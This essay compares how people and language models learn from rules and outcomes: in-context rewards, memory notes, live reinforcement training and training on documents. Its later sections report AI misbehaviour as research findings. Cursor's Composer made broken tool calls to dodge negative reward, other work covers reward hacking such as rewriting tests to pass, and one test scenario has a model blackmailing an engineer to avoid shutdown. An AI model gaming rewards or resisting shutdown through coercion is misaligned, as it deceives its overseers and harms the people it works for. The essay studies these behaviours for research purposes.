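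A third test set the strategies against each other. The middle picture was familiar, but the ring now pointed to a different digit from the one that picture had gone with in training. People and networks trained on varied pictures mostly followed the ring, while those trained on repeated pictures mostly relied on memory. This shows that the variety of past examples can determine whether a learner relies on the present display or on memory. Both strategies were learned from feedback on the participants' own answers, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone else supplies the rule.

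Calling the two strategies "in-context" and "in-weights" can also mislead. A network that uses the ring reads the digit from its context, but it learned the three-step procedure in training and stores it in its weights. For people, the labels describe only patterns of answers, because nobody examined where their brains stored what they learned.

When the experimenters mixed varied and repeated pictures, 34% of people and 62% of networks learned both strategies. They also trained 50 people on varied pictures first and repeated ones second, and another 50 in the reverse order. Those who began with varied pictures did better on new pictures and no worse when answering from memory. The networks didn't gain from either order, because the second strategy they learned replaced the first.

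The finding that only people benefit from an ordered curriculum is less secure than the resemblance. The experimenters had predicted the human advantage on new pictures, and the data support it moderately well. On a combined score for learning both strategies, the evidence for a difference was about as strong as the evidence against one. The networks were also tiny, with two layers, and started from random weights, while the adults had already been learning for at least 18 years.

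### Fast and slow learning in people

People also seem to learn in two ways. A beginner at chess can learn in a minute how a knight moves, but needs years to develop a feel for difficult positions. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, compare fast learning to learning in context and slow learning to learning in the weights. Fast learning depends on working memory, which holds a small amount of information for immediate use. If they are right, models and people share the division between weights and context.

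Their main idea is that success at fast learning, in the context, holds back slow learning, in the weights. A network changes its weights in response to errors, so if it can work out the answers from examples in its context, it makes few errors and its weights change little.

Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 12,000 sorting tasks with simple rules, until the networks could solve new ones from examples in the context. They then gave the networks further tasks while letting their weights change. People learn categories with a simple rule better when they see all the examples of one category before the next, but do better with mixed examples when there is no simple rule. The networks showed both effects. They solved tasks with a simple rule from the context, so their weights changed little. When there was no simple rule, they had to rely on changes to their weights, and if they saw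 one category at a time, learning the second erased much of what they had learned about the first.

The researchers had built part of this result into the networks by presenting the practice tasks in blocks. But two ordinary language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, also did better with blocked examples on a related task, without that practice. Prior learning may therefore explain some of the difference that Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found between people and networks that had no prior training, although the two studies varied the order of examples in different ways.

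The theory also predicts that faster learning leads to weaker retention. When Russin and colleagues hid some of the context from their networks, the networks learned more slowly and made more errors, but they remembered more when tested later without examples in the context. In experiments, people who had more to keep in mind also learned more slowly and retained more afterwards, and recordings of their brain activity showed stronger signs of surprise at rewards while they learned. Park and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned language models on news items. If the context of the training examples included the news item, the models learned almost nothing from fine-tuning, because they could already predict the answers and there was little error to correct.

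This research makes it hard to argue that people have one kind of learning and models another. The remaining difference is timing. In a person, both kinds of learning can happen during the same experience. This was also true of Russin and colleagues' networks when the researchers let the weights change, but a deployed language model normally runs with its weights fixed.

Russin and colleagues' account suggests how this difference could matter when instructions go out of date, though they did not study that case. A person who follows a correct rule meets few surprises, so slow learning from outcomes has little effect. After a reversal the surprises return, and slow learning can begin to weaken the old choice even while the person still believes the rule. A deployed model receives the same bad results as text, and because its weights are fixed, those results can change its next choice only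 through its response to that text.

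## What an outcome changes during a single deployed episode

When a person follows advice and loses, the loss can lower how much they value the option they chose. Advice can weaken this effect by changing how they learn. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) falsely told people that one option was the most likely to pay, or the least likely. The participants then chose between options that paid with different probabilities, and their choices kept following the instruction even though their experience contradicted it.

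Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. The instruction might distort what people learn, so that they overvalue the recommended option. Or people might learn the true payoffs, but the instruction overrides that knowledge when they make a choice. Computer simulations of both processes reproduced the main behavior. The equations that best fit the participants' choices supported distorted learning, in which an instruction magnifies the effect of outcomes that agree with it and shrinks the effect of outcomes that don't.

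### How distorted learning works

Decker, Lourenco and colleagues (2015), in *Experiential reward learning outweighs instruction prior to adulthood*, write out this learning rule. A person gives the recommended option a value, Q, between 0 and 1, and changes it after each try:

after a gain: new Q = old Q + A × η × (1 − old Q)

after a loss: new Q = old Q − (η ÷ A) × old Q

Here η is the ordinary learning rate and A is the strength of the instruction. If A is 1, the instruction has no effect. If A is 2, the person learns from gains twice as fast as usual and from losses half as fast.

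Suppose that η is 0.1, A is 2 and the option's current value is 0.5. A gain raises the value by 0.1, while a loss lowers it by only 0.025, so four losses cancel one gain. An option that pays 20% of the time produces four losses for every gain, and its value therefore hovers around 0.5. For an option that pays with probability p, the value settles where the average rise equals the average fall:

p × A × η × (1 − Q) = (1 − p) × (η ÷ A) × Q

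Solving for Q gives

Q = pA² ÷ (pA² + 1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and A = 2, this is 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or 0.5. Someone given no advice would settle at 0.2.

The learning rate cancels out of the equation, so the speed of learning doesn't affect the final value. More experience doesn't correct the error either, because in the learning model the instruction distorts every outcome for as long as the person believes it. In the Bayesian calculation for rock–paper–scissors, by contrast, the sentence about Sam gave him only a head start, which a few extra losses offset.

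Decker and colleagues tested 87 people aged 6 to 34 on a game about finding cheese behind colored mouseholes. One hole had cheese 30% of the time and its partner 70%, but an on-screen message recommended the worse one. Each participant saw this pair 60 times, mixed with two other pairs, and learned after every choice whether it was correct. A test without feedback then paired the recommended hole with another that had also had cheese 30% of the time. Adults chose the recommended hole 81% of the time, compared with 61% for children and 54% for adolescents. The adolescents' figure was indistinguishable from guessing, and the children's was only marginally above it.

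The adults' median value of A was 3.31. With that value, the formula gives the recommended hole a value of 0.82, higher than the better hole's correct value of 0.70. It therefore predicts that a typical adult would keep preferring the worse hole indefinitely, but participants of all ages gradually moved toward the better one. Decker and colleagues estimated A from the later test, and they consider choices made during learning a less reliable guide to value because people may be trying out hypotheses. Still, the mismatch is a reason to doubt that the formula fully describes what the adults were doing.

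Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, found more support for the other explanation. They told participants that a poor symbol had the best chance of being correct, gave them 240 rounds of practice and analyzed the choices of 103 people. In the best-fitting equation, people learn from gains and losses in the ordinary way, but the recommended symbol gets a fixed bonus at the moment of choice. With a bonus of 0.3, for example, a symbol worth 0.2 is treated as if it were worth 0.5.

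Distorted learning and a bonus added at the moment of choice can produce the same preference, but their effects would differ if the person stopped believing the advice. After distorted learning, the learned value would stay inflated until new experience corrected it. If learning had not been distorted, the bonus would disappear and the person would choose using a value that was already accurate.

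### An outcome as text

A deployed model's weights hold no running value of this kind. In each round, the model computes its next choice from its context, including any record of earlier rounds. Software usually saves intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, but it could rebuild them from the same text and weights.

A loss in round 41 can affect both round 42 and round 60 because the report of it is still in the context. If someone deletes the report and everything the model wrote in response to it, the effect disappears. Such an outcome is not reinforcement in the behavior analysts' sense, because its effect lasts only as long as the text does. The model may still choose better after reading the outcome, just as a person may choose a better train after reading a timetable.

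The difference also affects when an instruction can have an effect. In the distorted-learning account, advice that arrives after 40 rounds comes too late to distort the learning from those rounds, although a person might remember some of them and reconsider. A model given the same advice at round 40 uses all 40 reported outcomes again, together with the advice, to make its next choice, so the advice can change how much weight each outcome gets.

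### Whether models learn from reported rewards

AI researchers use the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for improvement that comes from a growing record of attempts and rewards. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple procedure that produced such improvement. The model attempts a task and receives a number labeled as a reward. The next prompt contains the task, all earlier attempts with their rewards, and an instruction either to try something different or to build on the best attempts so far.

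One test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of 100 puzzles in a single ordinary attempt. After 50 rounds of the procedure, it had solved 90%. It solved 49% when it made independent attempts and any correct one counted, so the gain didn't come only from having more chances. GPT-4.1 generated the rewards itself by rating each step on how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24.

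Song and colleagues argue that this passes a "duck test" for reinforcement learning, because the model's results improve as the record grows and worsen when the rewards are missing. But their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward very well. In one, they set every reward to zero, which implies that every attempt failed. In another, they removed the rewards but also told the model to try something different every time. Either change could affect the results for reasons other than the loss of information about which attempts were good.

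*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) varied the rewards more cleanly. The researchers gave Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, repeated attempts at programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a text game based on school science experiments. The reward for the programming problems was the share of automatic tests the program passed. In different versions of the experiment, the researchers reported the true reward, flipped it so that good attempts looked bad, replaced it with a random value or left it out.

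The model did better with any of these records than with none. Random or missing rewards worked about as well as true ones. Flipped rewards gave slightly worse results on the programming problems, but still much better results than no record. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing the earlier attempts.

In that experiment the records also diverged, because each version of the model added its own attempts. Kwon and colleagues next gave six models identical sets of five attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. In 213 of 360 model-problem pairs, the model did no better than it did without the record. In another 133 the model improved, but it did at least as well with random or flipped rewards as with true ones. Only 14, about 4%, were "reward-sensitive", meaning that the model improved and did best with true rewards.

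This count shows that true rewards seldom gave a visible advantage, but it doesn't measure how strongly the models responded to them. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would beat both the random and flipped versions about a third of the time by chance. They beat both in only a tenth of the 147 pairings that improved. Ties are a likely explanation, because a problem that the model solves equally well with every set of rewards counts as insensitive.

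### The pull of an earlier attempt

A further experiment measured the response directly. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts at a problem in the context and calculated how much the presence of one attempt raised the probability that Qwen-3.5-9B would write it again. They did this for the attempt with the lowest reward and the attempt with the highest:

| Rewards in the context | Rise for the worst attempt | Rise for the best attempt |
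|---|---|---|
| None | 0.416 | 0.162 |
| True | 0.360 | 0.173 |
| True, except that this attempt's reward was flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 |

The figures are average increases in log-probability per token. An increase of 0.416 makes each token about 1.5 times as likely. Merely showing the model a bad program made it more likely to write that program again, and the increase was larger than for a good program.

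The rewards moved these figures in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. A low reward made the worst attempt less likely to recur, and a falsely high one made it more likely. But showing the attempt at all had a larger effect than its reward. Showing it produced a shift of 0.416, while the largest shift from adding a reward was 0.058, about 14% as much. The comparison depends somewhat on the baseline, since changing the attempt's label from worst to best moved its figure by 0.114, or 27% of 0.416.

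The model's actual output followed the same pattern. Without the record, 16% of its programs happened to match one of the ten attempts. With the record and true rewards, 31% did. Setting all the rewards to zero reduced that share only to about 27%. Telling the model to avoid the repeated failures and try a meaningfully different direction left it at about 30%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record had a much larger effect, raising the share of programs that matched it from 3% to 13%.

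Outcomes showing that the attempts had failed did little to stop the model from copying them, and neither did an instruction, included in one version, not to repeat them. The extra copying disappeared when the researchers replaced the attempts with a short written account of what had gone wrong. A record of choices can therefore influence a model as a set of examples, apart from any information it carries about which choices work. This complicates the view that the model is choosing between following a rule and responding to outcomes.

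Both groups of researchers used ScienceWorld, but their models and other tasks differed, so both may be right about what they tested. In the Game of 24, the model received a reward after each step, which could help it find where an attempt had gone wrong. In the programming tasks, it received one number for a whole program, which gave it little indication of what to change. Kwon and colleagues also tested only small and mid-sized models, measured copying in only one of them, and studied only raw records of attempts. Their results are good evidence that improvement over repeated attempts doesn't by itself show learning from reward, but they can't establish how the largest models respond.

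### Learning a game without instructions

The largest models have since become very good at learning from the results of their actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no explicit instructions. A player must try things, notice what changes, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. In the *Results* table from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month. GPT-6 reached 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. Models from Google and Anthropic also scored above 97% that autumn.

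ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the largest version of GPT-6 with about 500 members of the public on the ARC-AGI-3 test. Players begin with nothing to copy, so a high score requires more than copying earlier attempts. Using OpenAI's own system for managing context, the model took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. It learned what the controls did from less experience than people needed, and its weights stayed fixed throughout.

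The model's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to write for itself. OpenAI's system, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, raised the best score to 99.9%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also depended on such a system. A consequence in an early turn can help a deployed model later only if the model can still read that consequence or something it derived from it.

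GPT-6 Astra often derived a set of rules. Its notes described how objects interacted and listed the actions to take in order, in a compact code it invented as it went. Skinner's distinction is hard to apply here because the model discovered the contingencies by acting, like someone learning a city by wandering through it, but then acted with the help of a map it had drawn. Its later behavior may depend on the notes as much as on the events they summarize, and the notes could go out of date like any other rules.

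ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no false instruction to overcome. Its game mechanics are also deterministic, so a single surprising result can prove that a belief is wrong, whereas a single loss to Sam proves little. The scores show that the best models can learn from consequences within an episode, but not how much weight they give a consequence that contradicts their prompt.

Smaller models remain far behind. According to ARC Prize, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November. The weak response to rewards that Kwon and colleagues found is therefore plausibly due partly to the limitations of smaller models. Testing a leading model with true, flipped and missing rewards would test this more directly than comparing scores on different tasks.

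### Failing to avoid what failed

A model can also have evidence of a failure in its context and not act on it. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 300 short exercises in which they had to apply something from earlier in a conversation without a reminder. In some exercises, a cue was followed several times by a bad result, such as a tool failure. The cue returned after a couple of unrelated exchanges, and the researchers checked whether the model's first action avoided the bad result.

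DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score, 65.3%, well below the five doctoral students who served as the human comparison. Performance was 75.0% when models had to favor an action but only 17.6% when they had to hold back from one. The exercises were only about 500 tokens long, so the earlier events probably still fit in the context, but the models often didn't use them.

This agrees with the finding that showing a model its failed programs did little to keep it from repeating them. It suggests that a bad outcome may change the behavior of people and models in different ways, even when both have access to it. A person burned by a pan may pull back the next time without recalling the burn, whereas a model has to use the written report of the burn when it chooses. The models in this test included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the scores are probably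 out of date.

### Withdrawing the rule

To test the difference between a changed learner and a changed text, an experimenter could give a person and a model the same false advice, let both make choices until they see outcomes that contradict it, and then withdraw the advice. If the advice distorted the person's learning, the person should still overvalue the recommended option. A model that starts a fresh episode should have no bias left from the advice.

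The earlier game changed neither the model's weights nor the new context, so the model is exactly as likely to choose Sam as if the game had never taken place. Individual choices may still vary, but the average over many repetitions shouldn't change. A lasting difference would mean that something had carried over, such as notes saved by the developer's software.

The prediction is less certain for humans. In the mousehole experiment, adults still favored the recommended hole in a test without feedback, but the experimenters hadn't yet told them that the advice was false, so some may still have believed it. In a better test, the experimenters would tell participants after the learning rounds that the computer had picked the recommended hole at random, and then offer them the choice between two equally poor holes.

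If people still preferred the recommended hole, the result would support the view that the bias distorts learning. The preference should then fade slowly. At the adults' median learning rate of 0.054, and with A back at 1, the error in the hole's learned value would halve about every 12 or 13 further tries. If the preference vanished as soon as people learned the truth, the result would support the equation favored by Tardiff and colleagues, which puts the bias in the choice and leaves the learned values accurate. People would then be more like a model in a fresh episode than the usual account of confirmation bias implies.

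Starting a fresh episode, though, removes the record of play along with the rule, whereas a person who stops believing some advice still remembers playing the game. The closer equivalent in a model is to delete the rule but keep the record of choices and outcomes, and a bias may well remain in that case. Suppose a model followed the sentence about Sam for all 80 rounds of rock–paper–scissors. After the sentence is deleted, the record still contains 80 choices of Sam and none of Alex. A model that tends to copy its earlier behavior would choose Sam again, but one that responds to outcomes would try Alex, because Sam had become hard to beat. The results on copying suggest that smaller models would often stay with Sam, while the ARC-AGI-3 scores give some reason to expect better of the leading models.

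Any such bias would come from the record, not from a hidden trace of the rule. If an experimenter gave exactly the same record to a copy of the model that had never received the sentence about Sam, both copies would have the same weights and context, so they would choose Sam with the same probability. This holds only if the experimenter also deletes any reasoning text that repeats the rule, since a remark such as "Sam is the weaker player, so I'll stay with him" would keep the advice in the context.

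The same comparison in people could give a different result. One participant could play with the false advice while a second, who had heard no advice, saw the same choices and outcomes. After the experimenter withdrew the advice, both would have the same evidence about the options. If the first participant still valued the recommended option more than the second did, the advice must have had a lasting effect that the evidence doesn't explain.

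Editing the record would show why a model stayed with Sam. If the record included both opponents equally often, copying it would not favor either one, so any preference would have to come from the reported results or from a tendency the model already had. Swapping the opponents' results would then show how much of the preference came from the results.

A third way to withdraw a rule is to leave it in place and add that it no longer applies. This is the only way to withdraw a rule from a person, and so it makes the fairest comparison of behavior, but it is a poor test of process. The three versions lead to different expectations:

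| How the rule ends | A person | A deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh episode with nothing carried over | Not possible | No bias from the rule |
| The rule deleted, the record kept | Not possible | Perhaps a bias, but the same one in a copy that never had the rule |
| A statement that the rule was false, with everything else kept | A bias that fades slowly if the rule distorted learning, or little bias if it affected only choice | Depends on how the model weighs the statement against the rule and the record |

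In the last case, a person and a model might both keep choosing Sam, the person because of an inflated value and the model because of the text still in its context. Only deleting that text would show the difference, but many systems built around language models now save some of it for the next episode.

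## Systems that carry outcomes from one episode to the next

Some systems have a model write notes about what happened and then add them to its context next time. A few companies keep adjusting a model's weights based on how people react to it. Either could give an outcome a lasting effect on behavior, as reinforcement does in people.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of improving AI agents with feedback in words and sorts them by what the feedback changes. Suppose a coding agent writes a program that fails a test. The agent can use the error message to repair the program in the same episode, or save a lesson for later ones. The developer can also collect many such failures and train the model on them, which changes its weights. The effect of an error message may therefore end with the episode, last as long as the saved lesson is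 kept, or carry over into all later use.

### Notes written from experience

Reflexion, an early system of this kind, uses what Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) called "verbal" reinforcement. One model attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, perhaps only as a success or a failure. Another model reads the attempt and the score, then writes a note in the first person about what went wrong and what to do instead. The next attempt starts with that note in the context. The system usually keeps only one to three notes, and the weights never change.

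Shinn and colleagues gave an agent notes from its earlier attempts at 134 household tasks in a text game, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The system wrote a note whenever the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials, the agent solved 130 of the tasks, while the same agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials. On questions about Wikipedia articles, adding a note raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than just showing the agent its previous attempt.

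A note of this kind turns outcomes into a rule, like the notes GPT-6 Astra wrote during its games. The outcome has not reinforced the model, whose weights stay fixed. But if we count the model and its notes together as the learner, a consequence has produced a lasting change in behavior, which fits the definition of reinforcement. That change still works through a rule, which can go out of date.

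Notes also leave out information that a full record would keep. After 40 rounds of rock–paper–scissors, a model might write "Sam is easier to beat." The note would read the same after four rounds, so a later reader can't tell how many losses should overturn it. Reflexion's tests couldn't reveal this weakness, because the task stayed the same between attempts.

### When experience goes out of date

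In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed the tools agents were using without telling the agents. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting by listing the participants under "attendees". The calendar service then renamed that field "guests". It still accepted requests with the old name but stored a meeting with no participants. Six models each completed a task and then a similar one, with the second task using either the same version of the service or a changed one.

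The clearest results come from services with incomplete documentation. For example, the documentation might list a task's priority as a number from 1 to 4 without explaining whether 1 or 4 is highest. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time. Those with valid experience always succeeded, but those with outdated experience succeeded only 23% of the time. The user's first request had stated what the numbers meant, so the agents with outdated experience were following an instruction that had once been correct, much like participants in the standard experiment.

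In those tests the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also ran tests that moved the experience into files, retrieved notes or saved scripts, with new tasks that depended on information from the earlier task. The silent change lowered success by 53 percentage points when the experience was in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points when it was stored in another form. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value. A stale note can therefore also make an agent insensitive to a change, though in this experiment it did less harm than the original conversation.

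People in the experiments could tell that something had changed because points were missing. The calendar service, however, sent its usual reply to a faulty request, so an agent saw nothing wrong unless it looked up the stored meeting. When agents used the old form and then looked, they corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 cases, so most failures came from not checking. Success rose from 45% to 79% when the service automatically returned the stored meeting. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a result showing the error and did not try again, which is closer to insensitivity as behavior analysts define it.

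A record can also last because it keeps an agent away from the evidence against it. Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, tested agents on an icy grid with holes and changed the layout twice. One memory system kept only the latest result of each move. After the first change, it recorded that moving down led into a hole. The second change made that move safe again, but the agent never chose it in 381 actions and failed all 20 attempts to reach the goal. A system that deliberately rechecked doubtful records succeeded in 15 of 20. The same can happen to people. Someone who avoids a restaurant after one bad meal won't find out that it has hired a better cook.

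### Notes against present evidence

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, removed the need to explore by showing agents the whole current grid as text. Some agents also received 64 notes, one for each square, describing the grid before it changed. About 14% of the notes were wrong. The table shows how often each agent walked into a hole when the changes came in clusters:

| Model | No notes | Outdated notes |
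|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 8.0% | 12.0% |

All four models identified outdated notes well when Sun and Zhang asked them to compare the notes with the grid. GPT-4o's deaths fell to 31.6% when it made this comparison first and the notes it rejected were removed. It had the evidence against the notes in its context all along, but without a separate check it often acted on them anyway. The benchmark's software wrote the notes, so this experiment shows excessive trust in supplied rules but doesn't show whether the agents also trust lessons they drew themselves too much.

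Memory can also help an agent adapt, since a note may record that something has stopped working. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts how often agents call commands that a rule change has made invalid. Adding memory reduced these calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but raised them from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models may have less trouble with rule changes. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), removing unannounced rule changes improved scores by 6.2% on average but made almost no difference to GPT-6-Sol.

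Outdated memory may still be better than none after a task changes. When Yin and Du reversed the rewards on the ice grid, agents with ordinary memory systems scored between 50 and 57.5, while an agent without memory scored zero. But after a hidden change in an online shopping task, the agents with memory scored 75 to 81 and the one without scored 87.5. Whether outdated experience does net harm depends on how much of it still applies and how well the agent could manage without it.

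### Saving the rule or the record

An agent can avoid stale rules by saving what happened and working out the lesson afresh each time. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared agents that stored records of their actions and outcomes with agents that stored rules and summaries drawn from such records. Storing rules gave worse results in seven of nine combinations of model and task. Success rates averaged 49.0% with rules and 53.5% with records.

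They also had agents derive guidance for each task and then either save or discard it. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it saved it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller, 96.0% against 92.7%. The tasks' rules did not change in these experiments, so the saved guidance had not gone out of date. More likely, a lesson from one task fit the next poorly.

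This seems to conflict with Reflexion's results, in which a note worked better than a record of the last attempt. But Reflexion used each note on the problem that had produced it, whereas Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested agents on new tasks. Advice such as "look in the second drawer" may be useless in a different kitchen.

Deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence. An agent that follows the rule leaves a record of its actions and may later derive the same rule from that record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this "error reproduction". They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it, but did not establish cause and effect. In a system with memory, a withdrawn rule could therefore leave a bias that lasts for many episodes. As with the record of 80 rounds against Sam, the bias would be in text that an experimenter can find and delete.

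### Training on live use

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In 2025 the company described how it trains the underlying model on people's decisions to accept or reject these suggestions. The editor sends the model more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

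0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make the suggestion only when people would accept it more than a quarter of the time. The real reward also takes account of factors such as the size of the suggestion.

Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came mostly from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

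By 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor computes rewards from users' responses across billions of tokens of use, adjusts the weights and tests the new version for faults before release. In trials that gave different versions to different users, the trained model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

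This is reinforcement in the behavior analysts' sense, and it continues after release. The model's behavior followed the contingency actually in force, even where that differed from the one its developers intended. The company at first discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, and the model came to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. It also began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize code it hadn't written. Engineers then counted broken calls as failures and changed the reward to stop the decline in editing.

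Some training on live use connects a user's reaction to the weights less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models that developers make more engaging through repeated cycles of training, using prompts from live traffic. The developers choose prompts partly by how a separate model scores the responses, and this score takes the place of the user's own reaction.

### Whose behavior an outcome changes

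A person who loses a game can choose differently in the next round. But when a user rejects an edit from Composer and asks for another a minute later, the same weights usually produce the new edit, because the next update may be hours away. In that case, the rejection can affect the new edit only through the context.

That update combines the reactions of many people. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours. Suppose that one user in a thousand begins to reject every suggestion of a kind that people had accepted 60% of the time. The overall acceptance rate falls only to 59.94%, so under the simplified reward, making those suggestions still has a higher expected reward than withholding them. The model can learn to treat this user differently only if something in the context, such as the user's code, distinguishes them from other users. One person's reversal may therefore have almost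 no effect on the weights, even though the model learns continually from its users. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, which would combine reactions from fewer people.

The new weights then apply to everyone who uses the model. Someone who has never rejected a suggestion will see fewer suggestions because other people rejected theirs. A person who learns from a loss does not change other people's behavior in this way.

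| Learner | What an outcome can change | When it can first matter | Whose later episodes it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model without memory | The current context | The next response | No one's |
| Fixed model with notes | The context and the notes | The next response | Those of any agent that reads the notes |
| Model trained on live use | The context, and later the weights | The next response; for the weights, the next update | Every user's |
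| A person | The person | The next choice | That person's |

The first disanalogy holds completely for a fixed model without memory, because outcomes do not reinforce it. Adding notes does not change this for the model, but it lets outcomes lastingly change the behavior of the whole system. Because that change depends on text, research on how people follow rules is a better guide to it than research on how rewards shape behavior. For a model trained on live use, the disanalogy holds only between updates. Even with updates, the learner is a series of versions responding to the average user, and a developer can restore an earlier version's weights.

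Developers can also combine the two methods. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) studied changes to context and weights after deployment, and its results suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use stored experience. Rewards could teach a model to check its notes before relying on them if the training tasks included changes the model wasn't told about, but could teach it to skip the check if the tasks never changed.

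## Rules a model reads during training

Training changes a model's weights, so a rule in a training document, unlike one in a prompt or a saved note, can affect the model in conversations where the rule never appears.

### Acting on a description

In an early demonstration, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin, for example, answers every question in German, and Aardvark gives a country's telephone code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) on descriptions of the chatbots but not on examples of their answers. The test prompt then named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model had to reply without writing any reasoning text. To pass as Pangolin, it had to answer in German although the prompt was in English and didn't mention German. The researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model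 has to use information from its training that is not in its context.

When the training data repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the model succeeded in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the success rate rose to 17%, probably because a model can predict a repeated sentence by learning its exact words, whereas paraphrases share little except their meaning. Examples of other chatbots at work raised the success rate only when the training data also included paraphrases.

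In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues combined the descriptions with rewards. They trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write movie reviews, giving it up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 updates, a copy that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. A copy without those descriptions never discovered the bonus. The first copy then tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The description had led the model to a behavior that the rewards could strengthen, and which afterwards no longer depended on the description. Skinner similarly expected his ship's commander to rely less on rules as he gained experience.

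### Documents about how models behave

Developers now train models on such documents deliberately. Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and behavior it intends for its models, and describes it as crucial to their training. Experiments that vary the documents show more directly how training on them affects a model.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained several models further on one of two sets of invented documents. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. Neither set contained examples of hacking, but one described a Claude that hacks rewards whenever it can, and the other described a Claude that never does.

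*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of them, about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. It then tested the models in fictional scenarios, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

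| What the model read about | What the researchers measured | Without the documents | With the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude that always hacks rewards | Responses that hack the reward | 4.7% | 9.1% |
| A Claude that never hacks rewards | Responses that hack the reward | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| AI systems behaving badly | Choices of the worse of two actions | 45% | 51% |
| AI systems behaving well | Choices of the worse of two actions | 45% | 9% |
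| Claude's constitution, plus stories | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

The reward-hacking figures come from the largest model in a series. Most of the effect faded after more realistic training, and Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary. The fall from 45% to 9% may overstate the effect, because Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents for each test question. On questions with no matching documents, though, reading about good behavior still reduced bad choices from 40% to 6%, while reading about bad behavior made no difference. Much of the benefit also remained after further training.

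Few of these texts are simple rules. A story about an AI that refuses to blackmail anyone is closer to what Skinner called a pattern to copy. A sentence about what Claude does can guide a model only if the model applies it to its own output, just as a person must recognize that a notice for "residents" applies to them. Kutasov and colleagues found signs that their models did not fully connect Claude with themselves, because the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

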